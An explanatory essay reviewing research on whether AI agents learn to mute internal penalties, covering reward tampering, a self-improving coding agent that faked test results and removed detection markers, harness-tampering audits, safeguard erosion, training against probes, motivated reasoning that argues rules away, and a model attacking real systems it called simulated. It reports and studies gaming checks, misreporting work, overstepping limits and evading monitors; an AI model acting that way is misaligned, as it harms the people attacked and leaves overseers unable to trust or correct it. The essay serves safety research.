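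McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, rebuilt the five tasks for a smaller model, GPT-4o mini. With the standard training method, the model never rewrote its reward function. They then collected training examples by instead showing the model its reward after each attempt and letting it reflect and try again. After this training, the model rewrote the function in rare cases in two of three runs. In one of them, it wrote that the change would "trick the oversight".

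Reflection without training never led a model to rewrite its reward function. It did lead models to falsify the checklist, and the most susceptible model did so in up to 97 per cent of its sequences of attempts. But dishonesty was the only way to score well on these tasks, and the prompt kept asking the model how it could do better. The results therefore show what models can discover under pressure, but they don't measure how often models would behave this way in ordinary use.

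Newer coding models also look for shortcuts. In *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), nearly every model tested on hard programming problems tried to find the answer instead of working it out, for example by searching a project's history for the official fix. This differs from editing the scoring code, because a stolen answer can pass an unaltered test. The paper attributes the habit to training environments that leaked answers, and reports that it persisted in an environment that didn't. An agent that had learned to mute its guilt during training might likewise keep looking for ways to do so after engineers blocked the first.

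### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after a hypothetical program that Jürgen Schmidhuber described in *Goedel Machines*. That program could rewrite its own utility function, but only after proving that the change was useful according to its current utility function, as a current-utility agent would require. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test in *Darwin Gödel Machine*.

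Their system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and a harness. The harness is the code around the model that runs it as an agent, including its prompts, tools, memory and checks. In each iteration, an agent edits its own harness, and the new version takes a programming test and joins an archive if it still works. Versions with higher scores are more likely to be used to produce later ones. The language model never changes. Over 80 iterations, the best score on a benchmark of real software problems rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

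The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes made up a tool's use and result instead of using the tool when its record of past work grew long. In one case, it reported that six software tests had passed when it had run none of them. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, explains that these false logs stayed in the agent's record, so the agent later treated its changes as having passed the tests.

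Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix this fault. To detect it, they had the harness add special markers to the record whenever a tool really ran. A model that imitated a tool call would tend to copy the markers, so markers in the model's own text exposed the imitation. Each version of the agent attempted three programming tasks. On each task, it could earn up to 1 point for inventing nothing and, if it passed that check, up to 1 more for using tools in every call to the language model. Its final score was its average across the tasks, out of 2.

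Sakana AI reports that many versions reduced the problem. In a run of 150 iterations, version 96 scored 1.67, equivalent to full marks on two tasks and half marks on the third. The earlier versions it was built from had improved the record of tool use and then tried several remedies, such as deleting invented tool results from the text.

Version 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after two modifications to the original agent. It had stopped putting the markers in the record, despite instructions not to change them. The fault remained, but the check could no longer detect it, so this was suppression. Sakana AI says that markers disappeared "in some cases", and that the researchers noticed because the archive records every change.

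It isn't clear that version 114 came from an attempt to cheat. The agent replaced the markers with what it called a "structured format" in the code comments, which could have been ordinary tidying. Zhang and colleagues had also hidden the checking functions from the agent while it edited itself. But they found this kind of cheating more often when the agent could see those functions, which suggests that at least some edits were aimed at the check. They don't say how much more often.

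### How common such edits are

Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, searched the published records of five systems for similar edits. They define "harness tampering" as any edit that compromises how the system runs, scores, selects or records its versions. In one example, a mostly harmless change included two lines that replaced the agent's measured accuracy with a perfect score before saving the result.

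| System | What it changes | Iterations flagged | Findings per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | The design of an agent | 84.6% | 1.12 |
| Hyperagents | Its own code, including how it improves itself | 73.6% | 0.94 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own harness | 63.1% | 1.18 |
| ScientistOne | The workspace for a research task | 29.6% | 0.31 |
| AFlow | The sequence of steps in a task | 18.3% | 0.18 |

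The auditor was itself a language model, GPT 5.6 Luna. Wang and colleagues measured its errors by planting tampering edits in real changes, along with harmless edits that had the same apparent purpose. Luna found 74.9 per cent of the tampering edits and wrongly flagged 6.3 per cent of the harmless ones.

The 6.3 per cent applies to each harmless edit that looks like tampering, and an iteration can contain several. If an iteration contained three such edits and Luna's errors were independent, Luna would raise at least one false alarm about 18 per cent of the time, which equals AFlow's entire rate. False alarms are much less likely to explain the Darwin Gödel Machine's 1.18 findings per iteration, since that would take about 19 such edits per iteration. Luna also misses about a quarter of planted tampering, so the true rates could be higher or lower than those in the table.

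Most of these findings probably don't involve an agent removing a penalty. The category also includes attributing a result to the wrong version, leaving out a required component and reading files without permission. Intent doesn't matter, so a careless bug can count, and the edit need not have improved the agent's score. The rates therefore can't be compared with the figure of under 1 per cent for models that rewrote their reward function.

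Luna classified 59 per cent of its findings on Hyperagents as changes to evaluation. But Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, kept the official scoring out of the system's reach, so many of these edits may have affected only measurements the system made for itself. One version, for example, wrote its own program for tracking performance. Corrupting that record wouldn't directly raise the official score, but it could mislead later versions that used it to plan improvements.

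Some edits made in the first ten iterations also survived to the end of runs lasting 80 to 100. The best final agents carried an average of 3.5 flagged edits in the Darwin Gödel Machine and 5.2 in Hyperagents, so choosing the highest-scoring agents evidently doesn't remove such edits.

### Losing a safeguard that seems to do nothing

A self-improving program can also lose a penalty when losing it brings no benefit. Suppose a sales agent has two separate guilt signals, each of which subtracts 15 when it cheats a customer for a gain of 10. Cheating is worth −20 with both signals and −5 with one, so if an edit deleted one signal, the agent would still behave honestly and a test of its conduct would show no difference. If another edit then deleted the second signal, cheating would be worth 10.

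*Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) studied this kind of loss in programs that keep an edit only if the new version does better on a batch of tasks. In one environment, an assistant's notes contained login details, some of which belonged to other people. The first of four written safeguards told the assistant whose details each note contained. The other three told it to compare those details with its user's, to check the account after logging in, and never to act on anyone else's account. With the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, either of the first two safeguards alone prevented nearly all misuse.

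Across two environments, So and colleagues ran 411 series of edits. In 393 of these series, the researchers proposed deleting one safeguard at a time and recorded whether the program accepted the deletion. In the login environment, deletions that left the assistant adequately protected caused new misuse in 1.6 per cent of paired tests, compared with 42.2 per cent for deletions that left it exposed. A check of four risky tasks would detect the 1.6 per cent effect only about 6 per cent of the time.

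Deleting a safeguard made little real difference to the assistant's success at its tasks, so whether the edit survived depended largely on chance. A program that accepted any improvement on a batch of 40 tasks accepted 48 per cent of the deletions. Five of its six series ended without adequate protection, and four had no safeguards left. When So and colleagues required a statistically significant improvement, the program accepted 4 per cent of the deletions and all six series remained protected.

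A stricter test doesn't help if the safeguard really does hinder harmless work. The other environment simulated clearing old files from a computer service. When the agent had only three steps for each job, it completed 30 per cent of the harmless jobs with all its safeguards and 100 per cent without them. Even with the significance test, 7 of 12 series using DeepSeek lost their protection.

Larger tests can make the problem worse when a safeguard lowers performance. In a version run by So and colleagues, requiring the agent to ask the owner before deleting a file lowered success by 15 percentage points. All six series kept this safeguard with batches of 20 tasks but lost it with batches of 40, because the larger test could detect that removing it improved performance. Guilt that makes a sales agent turn down profitable sales would be vulnerable in the same way if the test counted only sales.

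The damage may not appear until something else changes, such as the model. After one series of deletions, the assistant misused login details in 2.5 per cent of runs with DeepSeek, but in 57.5 per cent with the weaker Qwen3-30B in the same harness. DeepSeek could rely on any of several safeguards, while Qwen depended mainly on the label showing whose details they were.

So and colleagues tested two remedies. The first forbade edits to the safety instructions. The second accepted a new version only if it stayed safe after losing any one of its remaining safeguards. Under the second rule, no series in the login environment ended unprotected. For the sales agent, this rule would mean switching off each guilt signal in turn and checking that the other still prevented cheating.

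Because So and colleagues planted most of the deletions, their results don't show how often real systems lose safeguards this way. In 18 series, a language model wrote its own edits. It rarely deleted safeguards outright, but it rewrote the checks inside them, often making them weaker. Safeguards can be deleted or weakened like this even if the agent doesn't want relief.

### How far scoring code resembles guilt

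The markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine worked more like an outside sanction than like guilt. A separate check used them to detect what the agent had done and then lowered its score. Removing them was like an embezzler shredding the accounts, which would defeat an auditor but wouldn't relieve the embezzler's guilt.

Unlike guilt, the markers also did nothing to discourage the language model while it was inventing a result. The low score came later and influenced which versions became parents. Any reluctance to invent results that Claude had learned in training would have been in its weights, which the system couldn't edit, although a new prompt might have weakened the effect of that reluctance.

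The grades in Africa and Ting's experiment are somewhat closer to guilt because the model judged its own work, but a grade is still something the model writes down. A salesman whose bonus depended on reporting a clear conscience would probably learn to report one, whether or not he still felt guilty.

The comparison is strongest when an engineer implements guilt in code that the agent can edit. A coding agent with access to θ, the number that controls guilt sensitivity in Nguyen and colleagues' formula, could set it to zero as easily as it could remove a marker. The Darwin Gödel Machine results suggest that telling the agent not to touch the number wouldn't be enough to protect it. If training instead builds guilt into the model's weights, these self-editing experiments are much weaker evidence, because none of the programs could change the weights of the language model they used.

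The results don't refute the view that an agent will protect what it values, even when it can edit its own guilt. Zhang and colleagues told the agent to leave the markers alone, but they didn't train it to care about keeping them. An agent that valued honesty and understood that the markers helped keep it honest would have had its own reason to leave them in place.

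## Does training against an internal penalty change the conduct or the reading?

Unlike the self-editing programs, a language model has weights that training changes, so training can alter both the model's conduct and how the model represents that conduct. Both changes can affect a guilt signal read from the model's internal states.

The closest equivalent to such a signal in today's models comes from a probe, a small classifier that detects a concept such as dishonesty in the model's internal activity. Researchers use the probe's output as a penalty and train the model to reduce it, much as Byrnes's proposal to base rewards on thoughts would require.

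### Two ways to lower the reading

To build a probe, researchers record a model's activity while it processes honest and dishonest texts, then look for a boundary between the two sets of recordings. In its simplest form, the probe gives each word the score

z = **w** · **h** + b

where **h** is the activity at one layer of the network, **w** holds a weight for each part of that activity, and b is a constant. A positive score counts as dishonest. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers in Zurich and Tübingen used a penalty of max(0, 1 + z), which reaches zero only when the score falls to −1.

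Suppose a sales agent writes a misleading pitch and the probe scores its internal activity at 2, which gives a penalty of 3. Training can bring the score down to −1 by making the agent write an honest pitch instead. It can also leave the pitch misleading and change the internal activity so that the probe scores it at −1. Either way, the penalty falls to zero. The second change can happen even if the agent doesn't know about the probe or intend to deceive anyone, because training adjusts each weight in whichever direction lowers the penalty. In other studies, some training setups lowered such readings while the conduct continued.

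### Refitting the probe as the model changes

The Zurich and Tübingen researchers trained two fairly small models that already complied with harmful requests. One was a version of Llama 3 without its usual refusals, and the other was an early Mistral model that had never learned to refuse. The probe penalty was the only part of the training that discouraged harm. A second term kept each model's answers to ordinary requests close to the originals.

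When the researchers left the probe unchanged, the penalty fell to zero but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they refitted the probe to the model's current activity after every training step, harmfulness fell much further. Training against a fixed probe can lower the penalty by moving harmful activity across the probe's boundary, but refitting moves the boundary to follow that activity.

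They also trained a larger model, Qwen3-14B, against probes for dishonesty. Their test, MASK, establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to contradict that belief. The honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe, with no loss of general ability. For example, the original model agreed to write an article exposing the *Tyrannosaurus rex* as a hoax, whereas the trained one objected that the animal was real. The researchers reported whichever stage of training scored highest on this test while keeping at least 95 per cent of general ability, so the gains are probably slightly overstated. The test had only 100 prompts, too few to rank the types of probe with confidence.

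The concepts stayed readable. A new probe trained on the finished model ranked a dishonest text above an honest one about 98 or 99 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent before training. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz has called training against such tools "the most forbidden technique", because a model might learn to evade the tools that auditors depend on. The probe results are encouraging, but the researchers supplied the texts, so the results are weaker evidence about what a probe would detect while the model was composing its own lie.

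After retraining with the harmfulness penalty, Llama answered a request for a bomb-making tutorial by explaining that a "bomb" is a delicious dish and giving a recipe for chicken fajitas. It had reinterpreted the request rather than the norm, and its conduct did change. The models refused outright in at most 1 per cent of replies, and many replies, especially from Mistral, were broken text. A probe penalty discourages one kind of answer without specifying a good one, so a model can satisfy it by producing nothing useful, like the agents in *NormGym* that stood still. The honesty training didn't have this problem.

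### A penalty without a bonus

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) applied a similar penalty to cheating. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems, giving 0.5 points for code that compiled and 3 more for passing every test. The models could also cheat by overwriting the tests. Without a penalty, Phi-4-mini ended up doing so on 99.9 per cent of problems and Llama-3.2-3B on 78.9 per cent.

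To detect cheating, Wu and Tang looked for a "shortcut" direction in the models' activity. They compared 60 pairs of sentences that had nothing to do with programming. In one pair, a worker paid by the number of support tickets closed either closes them without fixing anything or fixes the underlying problem. The researchers then measured how far each attempt at a programming problem lay along this direction and compared it with the other attempts in its group. In the simpler version of their method, an attempt lost

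α × max(z, 0)

points, where z is now the number of standard deviations by which its reading exceeded the group's average, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is one-sided, because an attempt with a below-average reading loses nothing and gains nothing.

A two-sided penalty of α × z would reward below-average readings. With α at 2, an attempt with a reading 1.5 standard deviations below average would gain 3 points, as many as for passing every test. Wu and Tang feared that this would teach the models to suppress the reading. Similarly, a sales agent with a two-sided guilt penalty would gain points for each call on which it felt less guilty than usual, even if it treated the customer no better.

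This was their reason for the design, but they don't report an experiment comparing the two. A one-sided penalty stops rewarding the model for pushing the reading below the average, but it leaves some incentive to suppress higher readings. For example, lowering an attempt's reading from 1.5 standard deviations above the average to the average still reduces the penalty by 3 points.

The more successful version applied the penalty as a multiplier on the reward instead of subtracting it. The table also includes a penalty from an outside judge, a language model that classified each attempt as cheating or not.

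| Training, with the tests open to tampering | Phi-4-mini: cheats | Phi-4-mini: solves | Llama-3.2-3B: cheats | Llama-3.2-3B: solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Penalty subtracted | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Reward multiplied | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| Outside judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |

The "solves" columns come from tests that the models couldn't overwrite, and the "cheats" columns count what the models did when overwriting was possible. The improvement is therefore in conduct, not just in the reading. Models that never had access to the tests during training solved 15.2 and 6.8 per cent, so the best penalty recovered most of the lost ability.

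The multiplied version gives an attempt with an above-average reading

reward × (1 − α × s(z))

where s(z) rises from one half at an average reading towards 1. Suppose a cheating attempt earns the full 3.5 points with a reading one standard deviation above average. With α at 1, it keeps about 0.9 points, so cheating still pays. With α at 2, it ends up at about −1.6. Phi-4-mini cheated on 84.0 per cent of problems at the weaker setting and 24.9 per cent at the stronger one. This fits the rule from the worked example, in which guilt deters an agent only if it is at least as large as the gain. Multiplying the reward makes the penalty grow with the temptation.

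The outside judge did nearly as well, so reading the models' activity added little in this case. An internal reading should help more with offences that, unlike overwritten tests, leave no visible trace in the code. According to the paper, the reading comes from the end of the prompt, where it would be identical for every attempt at the same problem, so every attempt would get the same penalty. Wu and Tang presumably mean the end of the attempt.

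### Choosing between finished answers

The penalty in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* acts directly on the model's internal activity, because training calculates how each weight affects the probe's score. Another method uses the probe's scores to choose between finished answers. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tried both methods on Gemma-3-1B, a very small model, using abusive internet comments.

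In the version based on choices, the model wrote five replies to each comment, the probe picked out the least and most toxic, and training pushed the model towards the less toxic one. Toxic replies fell from 23 to 14 per cent. With an ordinary classifier that read only the text in place of the probe, they fell to 11 per cent. In the direct version, the model was trained to imitate the abusive comments, with the probe's reading added as a penalty. Toxic replies rose to 35 per cent, compared with 38 per cent without the penalty, but that difference comes from a single training run. Comparing the two versions is also unfair to the direct one, because its penalty had to work against training on toxic material.

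Wehner and Fritz then trained new probes to see whether toxicity was still readable. After the probe had chosen the replies, a new probe ranked a toxic reply above a harmless one 93 per cent of the time. After the text classifier had chosen them, a new probe did so only 77 per cent of the time, so toxicity was hardest to read after training that used no probe. With the direct penalty, the original probe became slightly less accurate, but a new one was as accurate as before. The model seems to have shifted its activity a little without making toxicity harder to find.

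Wehner and Fritz suspect that choosing between replies encourages the model to preserve the distinction the probe relies on. They can't tell whether the model stopped representing toxic thoughts or only stopped expressing them. Either result might be good enough for a guilt signal, since a norm against insulting customers doesn't forbid wanting to insult them.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B to make fewer false claims. Whenever a monitor flagged a claim, the model could maintain, retract or correct it, and probes scored any retraction or correction. The probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so the model being trained gained nothing by changing its own internal activity unless its words changed too.

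False claims fell by 58 per cent, but most of the drop came from inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote. Without those corrections, the trained model made 10 per cent fewer false claims than the original. It made about as many claims overall (63.4 per answer, against 63.6), so the reduction didn't come from saying less. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the behaviour was easier for the model than evading the probe, though they say more training might change this.

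The frozen copy is an imperfect model of guilt because it reads the agent's words and not the agent's internal activity, which makes it closer to an outside judge that thinks like the agent. If the agent learned about a product's fault after the researchers made the copy, the copy might find nothing wrong with a pitch that the agent knew was false.

### A machine that reads a person's pain

Something similar can happen in people, even when they want the machine to read them correctly. Zhang, Yoshida and colleagues (2020), in *Pain Control by Co-adaptive Learning in a Brain-Machine Interface*, gave 19 healthy volunteers strong and weak electric shocks to the hand while scanning their brains. On the first day, the researchers trained a decoder to use activity in the insula to tell strong shocks from weak ones. On the second day, the decoder estimated the strength of each shock, and a computer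 used the estimates to learn which of two stimulators hurt less.

The volunteers knew that the computer could spare them more pain if it read their brains accurately. Most tried to help, typically by concentrating on the pain, but the decoder's accuracy still dropped from 65 to 56 per cent. Guessing would give about 50 per cent, and the small advantage over guessing was enough for the computer to reduce the share of strong shocks to 43 per cent.

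An old decoder might do worse on a new day for technical reasons, such as the person lying slightly differently in the scanner. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained separate decoders on each day's recordings. Accuracy fell from 68 to 58 per cent in part of the left insula, but rose from 55 to 63 per cent in the pregenual anterior cingulate cortex, which helps regulate pain. The difference between responses to strong and weak shocks also grew in the periaqueductal grey, which relays this regulation to the spinal cord.

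The researchers suggest that the insula had begun to represent the volunteers' uncertainty about the next shock along with the pain, which made the pain harder to decode. But the closed loop always came on the second day, so familiarity with the experiment could have contributed. A second experiment, which recorded brain waves, included a control group. After the closed loop, the 28 people who had been in it reacted more sharply to small changes in painful heat, while the 28 controls did not. This suggests that the loop affected pain itself, though it doesn't confirm which brain regions changed.

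Nobody penalised the volunteers for a high reading, and their brains adapted within a session rather than over a training run. But their case supports the point that a reading can drift without any wish to hide. Zhang and colleagues recommend retraining the decoder periodically while the loop is running, much as the researchers in Zurich and Tübingen did with their probes.

### When conduct is easier to change

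Training favors whichever change lowers the penalty most easily, so a model needs to be capable of the good conduct. Capability mattered in some of Wu and Tang's experiments without a penalty. Phi-4-mini kept solving easier problems honestly and never settled into cheating. When the researchers limited how many correct solutions could count towards learning, both models turned to cheating sooner. A sales agent that couldn't sell anything honestly would be under the same pressure, and its guilt reading might then be easier to change than its sales pitch.

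A fixed probe on a changing model looks like the worst arrangement. Refitting the probe and reading from a frozen copy of the model both avoided its main weakness. Letting the probe choose between finished answers may also help. But refitted probes improved conduct even when training acted directly on the model's internal activity, so keeping the probe's reading accurate probably matters more than how training uses it.

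A designer also needs a measure of conduct that doesn't come from the probe. With the fixed probe, a penalty of zero would have looked like complete success. A designer can easily check whether an agent has overwritten a test, and MASK measures honesty by asking the model for its belief before applying any pressure.

If the penalty does change the conduct, the agent may have no signal left to mute. The researchers can remove the probe when training ends, and the model will still behave as it learned to. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports a test of how well this learned behavior resists removal. A standard tool for stripping out refusals raised the harmfulness of the ordinary Llama 3 from 0.09 to 0.76, but it raised that of models trained with refitted probes by at most 0.07. Turner expects penalties to produce this sort of agent, one that avoids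 the conduct without caring about the reading. The training runs were short, though, at 200 steps for Wu and Tang's models and 360 for Prasad and colleagues'. An agent that kept learning from its guilt for years would have far more time to learn how to lower the reading without changing its conduct.

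## Do trained models argue their rules away?

Training can also reward a model for doing what its rules forbid. Suppose a sales agent has learned not to mislead customers, then trains for months in a job where misleading pitches score higher. It might lose the rule, or it might keep the rule but conclude at each sale that the rule doesn't apply. Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can look for the second pattern there.

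### When the rule comes after the habit

In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained a habit into a small model, Llama 3 8B, and then gave it a rule against that habit, in five different settings. In one, the reward favoured full answers to harmful requests, such as how to rob a bank. In two others, the model advised people choosing between a safe option and a gamble, and the reward favoured safety in one and gambling in the other. The last two settings followed the same design, but the choice was between a payoff now and a larger one later. For each request, the model wrote 16 responses, and training pushed it towards the highest-scoring response and away from the lowest-scoring one.

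Over ten rounds of this training, Howe and Carroll tested the model on about 60 new requests per setting. The prompt included a written constitution that required the opposite of what the training had rewarded. In all five settings, the model followed the constitution less as training went on, and more of its reasoning was motivated. In one case, it reasoned that writing a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry and so help to combat racism. In another, the constitution called for the greatest long-term benefit, but the model recommended the immediate payoff on the grounds that the larger one might not be needed in a year.

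A second language model rated how motivated the reasoning was on a scale from 1 to 5. One of the researchers also rated 50 examples by hand, and the two ratings matched exactly in 27 cases and were within a point of each other in 46. That is decent agreement for such an imprecise judgement, though it comes from one rater and one setting.

The prompt may have encouraged the model to make excuses. In the four settings about choices, it asked the model what it thought the right answer was before taking it through the constitution, which could lead the model to defend a position it had already taken. Howe and Carroll therefore tried a stricter prompt that simply told the model to follow the constitution. The model obeyed more often on average, but in most settings it still obeyed less as training went on. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once.

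Whether the rule is a moral one seems to matter little. A model trained to be cautious distorted a constitution that called for risk, and a model trained to take risks did the same to one that called for caution. But these models had never learned the constitution and were given it only after their training. That makes it unlike guilt, which a person usually acquires before the temptation.

### When the rule comes first

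Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, first trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution of five rules, then rewarded it for breaking them. The rules were to avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six listed cheeses, such as mild cheddar, to six others, such as Roquefort. The original model had neither the national preference nor the cheese preference, so those two rules made it easy to see whether the first stage of training had worked.

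In this "character training", the model learned first from documents describing the rules, then from examples of answers that followed them, and finally from rewards given by a judge that checked its answers against the constitution. Afterwards it almost always chose the listed cheese and the American company.

Khursheed and colleagues then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems, while penalising answers to the same requests in plain words. In some runs they also kept rewarding the models for following the constitution on all other requests. The table shows how often the models gave seriously harmful answers to rewritten requests they hadn't seen in training. The original model did so 8 per cent of the time.

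| Model | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 82% | 92% |
| Original, constitution rewarded on other requests | 67% | not run |
| Character-trained | 51–71% | 85–91% |
| Character-trained, constitution rewarded on other requests | 16–32% | 57–73% |

Character training caused some delay, but the rule against harm may not be the reason. A model trained on the same constitution without that rule reached 59 per cent after 60 steps, in the middle of the range for models that had it.

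The models differed much more in their reasoning. By the end, 92 per cent of the character-trained models' harmful answers came after reasoning that the rules did not apply, compared with 34 per cent of the original model's. One model wrote that a shiv was "just a small weapon". Another, asked how to use stolen card details, wrote that its rule concerned harm to life and that this was a "non-lethal crime". This resembles denial of injury, a form of moral disengagement in people. The original model often gave no justification and treated the request as an ordinary optimisation problem.

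The constitution's rule stated that "a harmful request stays harmful however it is phrased or presented". That clearly covers a harmful request presented as a maths problem, so vague drafting doesn't explain this.

The reward also did not directly favour excuses, because the judges that set it saw only the final answers. More likely, the two kinds of training combined to produce them. The example answers in character training came from a model told to consider its constitution while reasoning, so the trained models had a habit of questioning requests. They called the request harmful or asked whether they should answer it before about 86 per cent of their seriously harmful answers, compared with 24 per cent for the original model. In a model with that habit, rewarding harmful answers strengthens whatever reasoning concludes that answering is allowed. The sales agent that judged its own breaches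 faced the same pressure.

Khursheed and colleagues acknowledge that their setting was contrived. Half of each training batch had the maths rewriting, and they tested only one model. But they cite a similar result from Colognese and Ward, who rewarded cheating in models trained to have different characters. Those trained to oppose cheating showed more motivated reasoning once they had learned to cheat.

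### Reminders and reasons

Khursheed and colleagues tried reminding the models of their rules by putting the full constitution in the prompt and, separately, by starting the model's reasoning with a sentence about checking the request against its constitution. Both reminders lowered the rate of harmful answers, but most of the effect of the opposing training remained, which suggests that the models had not merely lost sight of their rules.

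Across 3,458 comparisons with a neutral sentence that only restated the problem, the opening reminder produced a refusal in place of an answer 524 times and the reverse 153 times, a net gain of about 11 refusals per 100 comparisons. But a model that has learned to find exceptions can still find another exception after consulting the rule.

A model may be less likely to argue a rule away if it knows the reason for the rule. As Khursheed and colleagues describe it, *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), by Li, Wichers and colleagues, compared rules alone with the same rules accompanied by the values behind them, and found that models given the values were less likely to reinterpret a rule to justify breaking it.

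Khursheed and colleagues found no such benefit. One of their constitutions gave no reasons, a second told the model that the rules bound it because the constitution assigned them, and a third derived the other rules from loyalty to America. After the opposing training, all three groups of models were about equally harmful and made excuses about equally often. The model with assigned rules did better in just one variant, where the judge rewarded following the constitution only on plainly worded requests. There it gave harmful answers to 25–31 per cent of rewritten requests, against 45–65 per cent for the other two.

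The two studies tested explanations in different ways. *Model Spec Midtraining* measured reinterpretation on fixed tests, whereas Khursheed and colleagues went on to reward breaches for many steps. An explanation could help a model apply a rule to an unfamiliar case but fail to keep it following the rule once breaches are rewarded.

Some of the reasons were also weaker than others. In the third constitution, the model avoids harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. That reason has little to do with the victim, and a model could easily conclude that one answer to one user won't end America's lead. A sales agent that avoided lying only to protect its firm's reputation would have a similar excuse to lie whenever the customer was unlikely to find out.

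Results from before the opposing training weakly suggest that explanations help. In simulated office scenarios that tempt a model to leak documents or hurt people, models trained with the American reasons took harmful actions in 3.7 per cent of cases, compared with 6.5 per cent for bare rules and 9.6 per cent for assigned rules. The original model did so in 2.4 per cent. But Khursheed and colleagues did character training only once for each constitution, so the order could be due to chance.

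### What the opposing reward left alone

The models kept refusing harmful requests in plain words, as the training encouraged them to. They also kept some good conduct that the opposing reward had not targeted. The original model lied more under pressure after it learned to answer harmful requests, but the character-trained models lied barely more than before. They also mostly kept their taste in cheese, although their preference for America often faded.

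A separate experiment trained the models in coding environments that rewarded cheating. The original model's rate of cheating on one set of impossible programming tasks rose from 3 to 38 per cent, and the character-trained models also learned to cheat. Adding questions about the constitution to the training didn't reduce the cheating. But the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original model after the same training on short writing tasks with easily exploited scoring rules, such as a thank-you note marked by counting words like "grateful".

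So the exceptions seem fairly local. A sales agent that learned on the job to excuse misleading pitches might still report its expenses honestly, like the office worker who took printer paper but not cash. The protection isn't complete, because in the office scenarios every model took harmful actions more often after learning to answer the rewritten requests.

### Real targets that a model called simulated

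In 2026, Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, was taking part in a security exercise against a fictional company. According to its instructions, it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected, and it attacked systems belonging to real organisations.

Anthropic disclosed the case in July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. At first it accepted the model's reasoning and said the model had attacked real systems because it thought they were part of the exercise. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and concluded that the model's reasoning was biased.

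Early on, the model remarked that a website's defences smelled "like the REAL internet". In its next step, it reasoned that its plan would be unacceptable against a real target, then decided that the target was probably simulated. It still accepted the norm but disputed that the target was real, which was the condition for the norm to apply. Later, when real security companies reacted to what it had done, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

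Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run in isolation, and the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly read the evidence that way in only three cases, about 1 per cent of its actions. Some of this gap is reasonable, because only the model in the run had been told that it was in a closed exercise. The change over time is harder to excuse. When Anthropic paused the run shortly after the model had committed to its plan and asked about real-world effects, up to 88 per cent of its answers acknowledged that there might be some. Within about 200 further actions, this fell to about 15 per cent, even though signs that the systems were real had been accumulating.

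Direct questions could make the model's estimate worse. In one exchange, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent. Asked why it was going ahead, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent. In the worked example, guilt of 200 would deter an agent that saw a 5 per cent chance of a breach and stood to gain 10. At 2 per cent, deterring the same agent would take guilt of 500. Across many such exchanges, the model fell back on certainty that the target was not real 56 per cent of the time, and stopped or scaled down its actions 7 per cent of the time.

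Anthropic looked for training that rewarded excuses and didn't find it, although the experiments by Howe and Carroll and by Khursheed and colleagues might suggest that as the cause. Mild versions of biased reasoning appeared in 3.4 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0 per cent late on. Typically, the model argued that a test wouldn't check something or that a shortcut was technically allowed. Anthropic hasn't confirmed what causes the severe version, but it found that more training aimed at good conduct reduced biased reasoning.

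### Whether the excuse causes the act

A model's written reasoning may not cause its behaviour. In Khursheed and colleagues' experiment, the original model ended up about as harmful as the others, but only a third of its harmful answers included an argument that the rules didn't apply. A model can therefore learn to behave harmfully without learning to argue its rules away. A model that has learned to check its rules first might still need such arguments to behave harmfully.

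Howe and Carroll distinguish two ways a model's reasoning can go wrong. It can misstate how the model reached its answer, or it can accurately describe a process that was biased from the start. A biased process can still control what the model does, and in that case correcting the reasoning would change the model's behavior.

Anthropic tested this by editing the record of the Mythos 5 run and letting the model continue. When the signs of a real target were made stronger just before the model committed to its plan, the share of continuations in which it admitted the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead just as often, in about 45 per cent of cases. Only a flat statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, and even then it sometimes went looking for a simulated one.

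Another Anthropic model, which had attacked real systems in a similar exercise, was more affected by the statements in its reasoning. When it continued from a point near the end of its run with nothing added, it backed off within ten steps in 5.5 per cent of continuations. That figure was 14 per cent when Anthropic started the model's reasoning with a neutral opening. The model always backed off when the opening stated that the situation was real, and never did when it stated that the internet was simulated.

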